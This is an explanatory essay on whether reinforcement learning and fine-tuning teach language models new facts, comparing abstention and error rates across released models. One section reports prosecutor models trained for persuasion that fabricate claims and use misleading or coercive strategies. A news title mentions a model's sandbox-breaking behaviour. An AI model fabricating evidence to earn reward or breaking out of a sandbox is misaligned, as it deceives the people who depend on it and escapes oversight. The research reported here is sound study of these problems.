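Keeping only reasoning whose facts were all correct raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA and from 56.9% to 59.8% on the other questions. Gekhman and colleagues suggest rewarding such reasoning during training. The gains are modest for a method that checks every fact by web search, and fact checking added little in the KnowRL experiments.

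### The same dispute in mathematics

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning lets models solve mathematics problems they could not solve before. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models did better with a few attempts but that their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems in another benchmark. The base model had produced at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 it answered correctly. ProRL reports the opposite result after longer training. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, argue that both can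 happen in one run. In their account, early training strengthens solutions the model already finds often, and rarer, better ones become more likely only once the common ones approach their maximum probability. The question is still disputed, and a more recent paper, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), argues that training can expand what models are able to solve.

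These results may not carry over to facts. A model can build a new proof from steps it already knows. If it can factor a polynomial and reason by induction, a reward may teach it to combine the two and solve problems that neither step solves alone. But it cannot work out an obscure official's birthday by combining known steps, so ProRL could be right about mathematics even if reinforcement learning adds almost no facts.

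In mathematics, longer training gives a model more time to find methods that work on other problems. For arbitrary facts, it mainly gives the model more chances to guess the answers to the training questions, and on hard questions it also creates more chances to reinforce false statements. If a very long run expanded the set of trained facts a model could produce, that would therefore be weak evidence of better recall. An expansion on unrelated facts would be stronger evidence, because it would be hard to attribute to guessing.

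Lucky guesses are also harder to detect on factual questions. Yue and colleagues could check whether the steps in a solution led to the answer, but a correct birthday doesn't follow from steps that can be checked this way. Even if the model writes some reasoning first, the experiment with filler text suggests that the reasoning may have played no part in producing the answer.

Researchers who want reinforcement learning to teach new facts can supply the answers instead of relying on the model to produce them by chance. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) describes a method that first trains the model on the facts with supervised fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning, the method then adds the correct answer to the model's own rollouts, because those rollouts can all fail when a fact is new.

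## Experiments in which training does store new statements

Supervised fine-tuning gives a model the correct answers directly, so experiments with it show how a model stores new facts in its weights and what happens to the old ones. They also serve as a comparison for a more surprising result, in which reinforcement learning strengthened false statements that the models had made up.

### New facts at the expense of old ones

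Gekhman and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on question sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. After 50 passes through the data, the model answered every training question correctly, including those it had got wrong in all 170 attempts before training. This comes close to knowledge injection in the strict sense, although the model might have produced some of those answers before training if given more attempts.

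Learning the new facts damaged the model's recall of old ones. The researchers trained models on one category of fact at a time and tested them on questions about other subjects. The table gives the percentage of correct test answers at the best stopping point, usually after 5 to 10 passes, and after 50 passes:

| Training facts | Stopping point | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown | Unknown | All |
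|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaybeKnown | Best | 98.4 | 69.9 | 12.1 | 1.0 | 43.6 |
| MaybeKnown | 50 passes | 97.5 | 68.2 | 12.9 | 1.3 | 43.2 |
| Unknown | Best | 95.6 | 52.9 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 37.5 |
| Unknown | 50 passes | 55.8 | 36.6 | 12.2 | 3.2 | 25.8 |

After training on unknown facts, the model answered only 55.8% of the highly known test questions correctly, although it had answered all of them correctly with greedy decoding before this training. Training on MaybeKnown facts for just as long barely reduced accuracy on these questions.

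At the best stopping point, models trained on a mixture of known and unknown examples had learned most of the known ones but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples before training made almost no difference at that point. After 50 passes, however, the models trained without them did clearly better. In this study, unknown examples did most of their harm after the model had learned them.

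A simple regression describes test accuracy, in percent, across these mixtures:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u,$$

where $k$ is the number of known examples that the model has learned, divided by the size of the training set, and $u$ is the same for unknown examples. The formula predicts 44.2% for a model that has learned a training set of known facts and 28.6% for one that has learned a set of unknown facts. For types of question that were absent from training, the coefficients are smaller, at 3.2 and −3.0, but have the same signs. Learning where an obscure town is located can thus make a model worse at naming the founder of an unrelated company. This suggests that the model picks up a general habit of giving unfounded answers, and not just that new facts overwrite particular old ones.

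Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" prevented much of the damage. With equal numbers of known and unknown facts, this raised accuracy on attempted questions from 43.0% to 61.8% at the best stopping point. But the model attempted only 58.7% of the questions, so correct answers fell from 43.0% to 36.3% of all questions, and wrong answers fell from 57.0% to 22.4%. After 50 passes, accuracy on attempted questions was still 61.8%, while the model trained on the real answers had dropped to 38.8%.

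### The blind guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation of this habit. If a model can't work out the answers to unfamiliar training questions, it can still reduce its training loss by learning whichever reply does best on average across all of them. They call this reply a blind guess:

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i),$$

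where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $s_i$ is either the written answer to example $i$ or its reward function. The guess $P$ is a single distribution over replies, the same for every question. The hypothesis is that a model falls back on it when it meets an unfamiliar question after training.

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, they were always B or C. Both resulting models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even split over all four letters, and the second's approached an even split between B and C.

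The same thing happened with abstentions on TriviaQA. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions abstained more often as test questions became less familiar. Another model was trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions, and how often it abstained didn't depend on familiarity.

In reinforcement learning, the scoring rule determines whether a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. The researchers used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO, with +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. They tried two scores for abstaining, −3 and 0. A random choice among four options earns −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. On unfamiliar questions, the trained models guessed when abstaining scored −3 and abstained when it scored 0. Both kinds of training can therefore change how a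 model replies to questions it can't answer, without teaching it the answers.

Kang and colleagues found that graders can also learn to guess blindly. They trained reward models to judge whether answers were correct, and the models later accepted or rejected unfamiliar answers in general depending on whether the answers to unfamiliar questions in their training data had all been true or all false. In long answers, overestimated rewards did more harm than underestimated ones. Any method whose grader judges claims from memory, as KLCF's truthfulness model does, therefore risks rewarding false statements about unfamiliar subjects.

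### Invented people

Researchers can never be certain which real facts a model saw in pretraining. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore invented 3,000 people for *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5-1.5B on biographies of 2,000 of them. Facts about 1,000 of those 2,000 served as known training examples, and facts about the other 1,000 only as test questions. The remaining 1,000 people, whom the model had never encountered, supplied the unknown examples.

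They then fine-tuned the model on questions about all four types of fact. In each variant, they replaced the examples of one type with questions about unknown people. Accuracy on test questions of that type fell by about half or more:

| Type of fact replaced | Accuracy with known examples (%) | Accuracy with unknown examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9 | 25.2 |
| Death year | 65.0 | 32.2 |
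| Major | 51.9 | 24.4 |
| University | 44.2 | 17.9 |

Accuracy on the other three types fell by at most 3.2 points. On a set of real-world questions, it fell from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%.

The mix of examples within a type mattered more than the total number of unknown ones. When Dang and colleagues replaced only some of the known examples of a type with unknown ones, accuracy declined slowly until unknown examples dominated. When they also deleted the remaining known examples, even a small number of unknown ones reduced accuracy severely. The idea of a blind guess fits this pattern well. If every birth-year question in training is about an unknown person, the model at first gains little from using the name and can simply learn to produce plausible years.

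Measurements inside the model support this explanation. Accuracy tended to be lower when the model put less attention on the person's name as it produced the answer. Attention here means the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. Penalizing changes in the output of the attention layers reduced the damage on the affected type, which is better evidence than the correlation alone.

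The model could also recover the old facts. In another experiment, 80% of the training examples were unknown to the model and 20% were known. Accuracy was low when the two kinds were mixed at random, but when the known examples came last, it was close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Neither group included the people in the test, so the model can't have relearned facts about them. It must have kept those facts and temporarily lost access to them.

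This makes it harder to treat errors as a sign of injection. The researchers made only three passes through the data in the main experiments, but 20 when they wanted the model to learn most of the unknown facts, so the damage appeared before the model could have learned most of the new material. The damage to PaLM 2-S was small at its best stopping point, so small models may be easier to disrupt. Facts from a brief extra round of pretraining may also be fragile, but that can't fully explain the damage, because a similar test with real facts lowered accuracy on the affected type by an average of 37%.

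### Ranking a model's own answers

One way to avoid unfamiliar answers is to train on the model's own output. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues did this in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), before GRPO existed. They sampled ten short biographies of each of 296 people from Llama-1 7B and ranked them by the share of claims that Wikipedia supported. They then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one and needs no new samples during training.

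When tested on biographies of 59 other people, a model fine-tuned on the same kind of samples without ranking made 13.8 correct and 12.2 incorrect claims per biography. DPO changed this to 14.8 correct and 3.8 incorrect. Ranking the biographies by the model's own confidence, with no outside source, gave 10.6 correct and 2.9 incorrect. The gain came mainly from leaving out false claims, and since the test covered different people, newly learned facts are unlikely to explain it.

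However, Tian and colleagues ranked whole biographies, and the better of two can still contain errors. If one has 8 true claims and 2 false ones and the other has 5 of each, DPO favours the entire text of the first, including its 2 false claims.

### False statements inside rewarded answers

This problem may be larger when a model writes long reasoning and the reward depends only on the final answer. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) gives the example of a question whose answer is Mount Everest. In its reasoning, the model writes that the mountain is in Arizona and is 3,000 metres tall, then retracts both claims and answers correctly. GRPO gives the whole rollout a positive advantage, so training raises the probability of everything in it, including the sentence about Arizona.

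The experiments used six open models: four Qwen3 models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, Olmo-3-7B-Think, and OLMoE-1B-7B. In one set of runs, the models had an extra round of pretraining on the books and articles in QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and then learned to answer questions about them without seeing the texts. In the other set, finished versions of the models were trained on TriviaQA. Each run made one pass through 3,609 questions, with eight rollouts per question and no KL penalty.

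The researchers picked one correct rollout at random for each question, excluding questions on which all eight rollouts were correct, since these produce no update. GPT-4.1-mini looked for a false statement in the rollout's reasoning and checked it against the original text or the web. It then wrote a multiple-choice question with the false statement and three plausible alternatives as options. One of the researchers checked 200 of the TriviaQA statements labeled false by hand and agreed with 98% of the labels.

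By an automated count, 27% to 46% of the sentences in rewarded TriviaQA reasoning, or about three to five per answer, contained false statements. On QuALITY, the share was 44% to 55%.

### Measuring what the models stored

Atmakuru and Goyal saved each model at the start of reinforcement learning and at eight equally spaced points during it. Let $a(M_j, h)$ be 1 if the model at checkpoint $j$ chooses the false statement $h$ in the multiple-choice question, and 0 if it doesn't. If $p$ is the last checkpoint before the model wrote $h$ in training and $T$ is the final one, the memorisation score is

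$$m(h) = \frac{1}{T-p}\sum_{j=p+1}^{T} a(M_j, h) \;-\; a(M_p, h).$$

Suppose a model places Mount Everest in Arizona between checkpoints 3 and 4. It doesn't choose Arizona at checkpoint 3 but does at four of the five later checkpoints, so the score is 4/5 − 0 = 0.8. If it had chosen Arizona at every checkpoint, including the third, the score would be 1 − 1 = 0. The score therefore measures the change in the model's preference for a false statement rather than the strength of that preference.

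There were two comparison groups. One consisted of false statements from answers to 1,000 held-out questions, which the models never trained on. The other came from rollouts with wrong final answers, which training made less likely. These are averages over the six models, in percentage points:

| Source of the false statements | Score on QuALITY | Score on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in training | +5.66 | +4.01 |
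| Answers to held-out questions | +0.47 | −0.13 |
| Wrong answers in training | −0.17 | −1.98 |

Averaged over both datasets, recall of false statements in rewarded reasoning rose by 4.83 points, compared with 0.17 points for false statements from held-out questions. Recall of the rewarded statements rose for every model on both datasets, by between 3.2 and 6.9 points. On average, a model chose about five more of every 100 such statements after training than before.

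The third row of the table, which covers statements from wrong answers, is arguably the most convincing control. The models wrote the tracked training statements slightly after the "before" checkpoint, so some of the rise in the first row could be ordinary drift. Statements from wrong answers have the same timing, yet their recall generally did not rise. The negative advantage may have cancelled some drift, but the contrast still suggests that the direction of the reward mattered.

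Before the update, recall already averaged 74% on QuALITY and 40% on TriviaQA, well above the 25% expected from random choice, because the models had just produced these statements themselves. The QuALITY figure may also be high because GPT-4.1-mini wrote the alternatives without seeing the story, which could have made them easier to rule out. Training thus mostly strengthened existing inclinations rather than creating new beliefs.

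In some cases, the false statements seem to have displaced true ones. In 39 of 200 inspected TriviaQA items, the alternatives happened to include the true answer. On these items, choices of the true answer fell from 27 to 15 over one pass of training, while choices of the false statement rose from 8 to 14. The sample is small, but a shift away from the true answer is more worrying than a shift between false options.

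The models' accuracy on held-out TriviaQA questions rose by an average of 1.7 points over the same pass, so a standard test would have shown a modest improvement without revealing the stored errors.

### Retractions, hard questions and abstention

Models learned false statements about equally well whether or not they later retracted them. In a separate comparison on TriviaQA, the average memorisation score was 3.8 for statements that the model later retracted and 3.9 for those it did not. The difference was not statistically significant for any model. A manual check found that the labels were 87% accurate for retracted statements and 91% accurate for the others. Errors at those rates would shrink any real difference by only about a fifth, so they don't change the conclusion.

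This result makes sense because GRPO reinforces both the false statement and the later correction, but the correction depends on the reasoning before it. When the model is later asked directly where Mount Everest is, it may select Arizona without going through that reasoning.

Memorisation scores were generally higher on harder questions, where fewer of the eight rollouts were correct. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest this is because GRPO makes large updates for rare correct rollouts. The models may also have weaker competing beliefs about obscure subjects, which would make their preferences easier to shift. Average scores barely changed when the researchers switched to PPO, so memorisation itself doesn't depend on GRPO's within-group comparisons. There may be a trade-off, because hard questions were also the most useful for improving recall in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

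The researchers then replaced one of the alternatives in each question with "none of the above". After a model was rewarded for reasoning that contained the false statement, its rate of choosing this option fell by an average of 7.23 percentage points, from about 30% to 22%. For statements from held-out questions, the rate changed by an average of 0.07 points, and for statements from wrong answers, it rose by about 8 points. Choosing "none of the above" is a claim that every other option is false, which isn't quite the same as admitting ignorance, but a model that has become less likely to reject a false statement will probably also be less likely to abstain.

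After a second training pass through the questions, the model generally recalled the false statements about as well as it had just after learning them. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 lowered the average score on QuALITY only from 5.66 to 5.14, but such a small weight makes this a weak test of KL penalties in general.

### Is this knowledge injection?

Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge that a model that chooses a false statement in the multiple-choice test would not necessarily write it unprompted. A second measurement, closer to ordinary use, was the log-probability of writing the false statement after the original training question. It rose sharply at the first checkpoint after the update and stayed higher, with no comparable rise for held-out questions. Neither measurement shows how often users would see the false statements.

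The reward also didn't depend on whether the reasoning was true, so the experiment doesn't test rewards that check the reasoning, such as FSPO and Ren and colleagues' KnowRL, which could penalise many of these statements. Such a check is hard to design. If the grader doesn't penalise false statements that the model retracts, they will remain in rewarded rollouts, where the model seems to learn them just as well. If it penalises every false statement, it may discourage the model from considering a possibility and rejecting it, which is often how reasoning models solve mathematics problems.

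The study does show that reinforcement learning can store specific content in a model's weights, even when the training data contain only questions and answers and no one intends the model to learn that content. After training, the model is more likely to endorse the false claim that Mount Everest is in Arizona. This rules out the broadest version of the elicitation account, in which such training affects only how a model uses facts it already has.

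On the strict definition, however, this isn't knowledge injection, because the models produced every one of these statements before any reward had reinforced it. Yang and colleagues could describe the result as another shift of probability among answers that the model could already give, this time towards false ones. The disagreement between the two accounts here is partly about whether a guess that training has strengthened should count as something new.

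A reward should strengthen true statements that the model reached by lucky guesses in much the same way as these false statements. A single pass moved recall by about 5 points on average, which suggests that this is slow. Tracking true but previously weak statements from the same reasoning would show whether they gain as much. If they do, reinforcement learning on long reasoning could add correct beliefs to a model, but only those that the model happens to write down itself.

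### Losing the ability to recognise fabrications

In all these experiments, the reward at least required a correct final answer. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026, not the TruthRL group) studied a reward that did not depend on truth. The models played the prosecutor in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court, and were rewarded for increasing a simulated juror's belief that the defendant was guilty. The rules restricted them to a fixed list of evidence.

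After 100 steps of GRPO, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B were much more persuasive. Against a sceptical juror, they also fabricated more than six claims per case, up from about one before training. To test whether the models recognised these fabrications, Wei and colleagues collected 100 fabricated claims from each of three stages of training. They then showed the case and the evidence to checkpoints from every stage and asked whether each claim was true.

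Later checkpoints accepted more of the same fabricated claims as true, and they did even worse when questioned in the middle of playing the prosecutor. Fabrications from later in training were easier for any given checkpoint to identify, so the decline wasn't caused by subtler fabrications.

Every claim in this test was false, so it can't distinguish a model that had become more willing to answer "true" from one that had lost the ability to tell true from false. Adding genuine evidence to the test would separate these explanations. The task also required models to compare a claim with a list in the prompt, not recall a fact from their weights, so the results don't show that the models came to store the fabrications as facts. Like the fall in "none of the above" answers, the results do suggest that training on false statements can make a model less likely to reject them.

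An additional training objective restored the models' ability to recognise fabricated claims to an almost perfect level, yet they used nearly as many misleading or coercive strategies per case as before. A direct penalty on such strategies reduced their number by more than half but did not make the models much better at detecting fabrications. The penalty worked less well on misleading strategies, which include fabrication, than on coercive ones. A model can therefore recognise a false claim when asked about it and still make such claims when doing so is rewarded, so improving its judgement of what is true does not remove the need for a reward that penalises false statements.

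## What released models show about accuracy, errors and abstention

Most of the experiments so far used small open models that researchers could test before and after training. Developers of commercial models rarely release the version from before a given stage of training, so outsiders can usually only compare one finished model with the next. This comparison is still informative if it counts correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

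### A small GPT-5 model and its predecessor

In a September 2025 article on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues compared two of the company's small reasoning models on SimpleQA, both without web access. o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini, which OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists as o4-mini's successor, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%.

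Errors fell by 49 percentage points and correct answers by 2, so abstentions account for the entire net fall in errors. The newer model was fairly good at choosing which questions to decline. It was right on 46% of the questions it attempted, compared with 24% for o4-mini. If o4-mini had declined questions at random until it attempted as few as the newer model, it would have got only about 12% of all questions right. TruthRL had much the same effect on Llama without documents.

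The larger models in the GPT-5 release changed much less. Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*, a page that collects published results, gives their correct and wrong shares, which leave the following shares for abstention:

| Older model → successor | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini → GPT-5-thinking-mini | 24 → 22 | 75 → 26 | 1 → 52 |
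| o3 → GPT-5-thinking | 54 → 55 | 46 → 40 | 0 → 5 |
| GPT-4o → GPT-5-main | 44 → 46 | 52 → 47 | 4 → 7 |

The share of correct answers differed by at most two percentage points within each pair. If scoring penalized errors, abstaining would help the small model's score most, since it can answer only about a quarter of the questions. But GPT-5-thinking got 40% of the questions wrong, so its score would also have improved if it could identify more of those questions and decline them.

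It is unclear what made the small model much more cautious. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that the o1 reasoning models declined more questions than the GPT-4o models, and suggests that reasoning may help a model detect when it lacks an answer. But o4-mini also reasons before it answers and declined almost no questions, so reasoning alone can't explain the 52% abstention rate. Either a penalty for errors during reinforcement learning or supervised examples of abstaining could have had this effect.

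### Three outcomes for the models of 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A model's score is its percentage of correct answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, so an abstention counts as zero. TruthRL's three-level reward uses the same rule.

The researchers' company tests new models and posts the results on a page it updates regularly, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). The page also gives a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread because correct answers don't enter into it:

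$$h = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly correct} + \text{declined}}.$$

A model that got 95% of the questions right and 5% wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100%, because it never declined to answer. The lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed in August 2026 was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion weights. It had probably declined nearly every question it couldn't answer.

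Subtracting the score from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers. What remains is abstentions and partly correct answers. The table applies this to three pairs of models on the original version of the test, without web search:

| Model | Figures from | Reasoning setting | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined or partly correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | November 2025 | high | 54 | 41 | 5 |
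| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March–April 2026 | – | 55 | 22 | 23 |
| GPT-5.4 | early 2026 | – | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | extra high | 57 | 37 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | maximum | 65 | 22 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | – | 67 | 24 | 9 |

(A dash means that the setting is not given with the figures. Because the published numbers are rounded, the last two columns can be off by a point or two. The row for GPT-5.4 relies on a news site, AIgazine, which gives an accuracy of about 50% and a hallucination rate of about 89%.)

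Google's models changed much as OpenAI's small ones did. Gemini 3 Pro took first place in the ranking shortly after its launch, with a score of 13. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed this mainly to the model's high accuracy. By April 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 3 Pro's successor a score of 33. Nearly all of the 20-point improvement came from replacing wrong answers with abstentions or partial answers. Accuracy may have fallen slightly, because by March Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 3 Pro at 56%.

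GPT-5.5, by contrast, gave about 7 points more correct answers and about 8 points fewer wrong ones than GPT-5.4, and it declined about as often. Better recall, newly learned facts or a change in the form of the answers could explain this, but greater caution can't.

Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 both scored 43, but 5.1 declined to answer less often, and its rates of correct and wrong answers were each about two points higher. As with Llama in the TruthRL control run, the extra correct answers could have come just from attempting more questions.

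In October 2026, the company replaced the test with version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Scores on the two versions therefore aren't comparable, but the new leaders can be compared with each other. Gemini 4 Carbon came first, with a score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. If $a$ is the share of correct answers and $s$ the score, both as fractions, then $s = a - h(1-a)$, so

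$$a = \frac{s+h}{1+h} = \frac{0.54+0.11}{1.11} \approx 0.59.$$

Gemini 4 Carbon therefore got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and 22% wrong, which gave it a lower score of 46. Fable's higher accuracy doesn't mean that it has more facts stored in its weights. Gemini would match it by getting about a quarter of the questions that it declined or answered only in part right. A second run with forced answers, like the one in the Binary RAR experiments, would show whether it can.

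### The limits of a single error rate

Developers often publish only one error rate. InfoQ (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 4.2% in OpenAI's internal evaluation, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The eight-point drop could have come from more correct answers, more abstentions or both.

Independent results narrow this down somewhat, though for a different set of questions. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' knowledge test fell from 92% for Sol to 51% for Astra. In September, Artificial Analysis gave Astra a score of 44. If both Astra figures come from the same reasoning setting, it got about 63% of the questions right and 19% wrong, and declined or partly answered the other 18%.

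The calculation for Sol requires its accuracy, but a range of plausible values is enough for a rough answer:

| Sol's accuracy, if it was | Sol's wrong answers | Sol's declined or partial answers | Fall in errors with Astra | Rise in declined or partial answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 4% | 27 points | 14 points |
| 55% | 41% | 4% | 22 points | 15 points |
| 63% | 34% | 3% | 15 points | 15 points |

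Abstentions and partial answers would therefore account for between half and all of the fall in errors. The range is wide because a hallucination rate alone doesn't show how many questions a model got right.

### Why successive models are a poor experiment

Even with complete figures for all three outcomes, readers can't tell what caused a change, because developers usually change several things between models and disclose little about their training. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI credits Astra's improvement to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment research. Astra also came from the company's largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If Astra learned more facts than Sol, it may have done so in pretraining.

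Differences in size cause a similar problem. When the ranking began, Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, and Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that this may have been because of its 3 trillion weights and the amount of computation used to pretrain it. On HalluHard, a test of conversations about law, medicine, research and programming, GPT-5-nano had a hallucination rate of 85.1%, compared with 71.8% for the much larger GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*.

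Large gains in accuracy are therefore hard to interpret. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic's summary of results for Claude Mythos Preview, includes a set of difficult questions called 100Q-Hard. Without web search, Mythos Preview was right on 60.1%, unsure on 12.9% and wrong on the remaining 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 41%. This 19-point gain is larger than any Yang and colleagues got on Natural Questions by training a fixed model, but the results don't show how much of it came from pretraining, model size or later training.

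Hallucination rates also depend on whether the model can search the web during the test. On HalluHard, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate from about 60% to about 30% with no change in its weights. Comparing an older model without search to a newer one with it would therefore overstate the improvement from training.

A commercial product may also use more than one model. When the safety filters on Claude Fable 5.2 block a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older Claude model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The AA-Omniscience entry for Fable 5 lists Opus 4.8 as a fallback, so some of the answers counted in Fable 5's score may have come from Opus 4.8.

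Newer models may also score higher because they have learned the test's answers. Artificial Analysis checked for this by comparing scores on public and private questions. Across 86 models, public scores were on average 0.2 points lower than private ones, so leaked answers probably don't explain much of the general improvement. The average could still hide an effect in a few models.

More pretraining or a larger network could easily explain GPT-5.5's additional correct answers. They are much less likely to explain why GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of questions when o4-mini declined 1%, especially as its accuracy did not rise. Developers usually shape that kind of behaviour after pretraining. The comparison between the two mini models is therefore good evidence that a developer can remove most of a model's errors without increasing its correct answers. It is weak evidence about reinforcement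 learning in particular, and almost no evidence about whether a reward for accuracy can also add facts.

### What a developer would have to publish

A developer could test this directly by publishing the outcomes for one model immediately before and after fact-aware training, sorted by how often the earlier version could already produce each answer. It would also have to track individual questions. Suppose o4-mini and GPT-5-thinking-mini had been the same model before and after training. Both of these invented breakdowns of 100 questions match their published totals:

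| Before → after | If training corrected no answers | If training corrected ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct → correct | 22 | 12 |
| Correct → declined | 2 | 12 |
| Wrong → correct | 0 | 10 |
| Wrong → declined | 49 | 39 |
| Wrong → wrong | 26 | 26 |
| Declined → declined | 1 | 1 |

The ten corrected answers could reflect either better recall or injected knowledge. Telling which would require checking how often the earlier version gave those answers when sampled, with reasoning both on and off. The developer should also report results on trained and untrained facts separately.

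The developer would need to use the same prompts and reasoning settings both times, switch off web search, and repeat the test with abstention forbidden. Because reinforcement learning for a commercial model typically covers mathematics, programming and much else, the developer would also need a control copy that went through the same training without the reward for factual accuracy. Only the difference between the two copies would measure that reward's effect.

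Running the test would take little compute compared with training a large model, since drawing 256 samples for each of 6,000 questions means generating about 1.5 million short answers. The control copy would take much more because it requires a second training run, but a developer could use a smaller model from the same family for that part.
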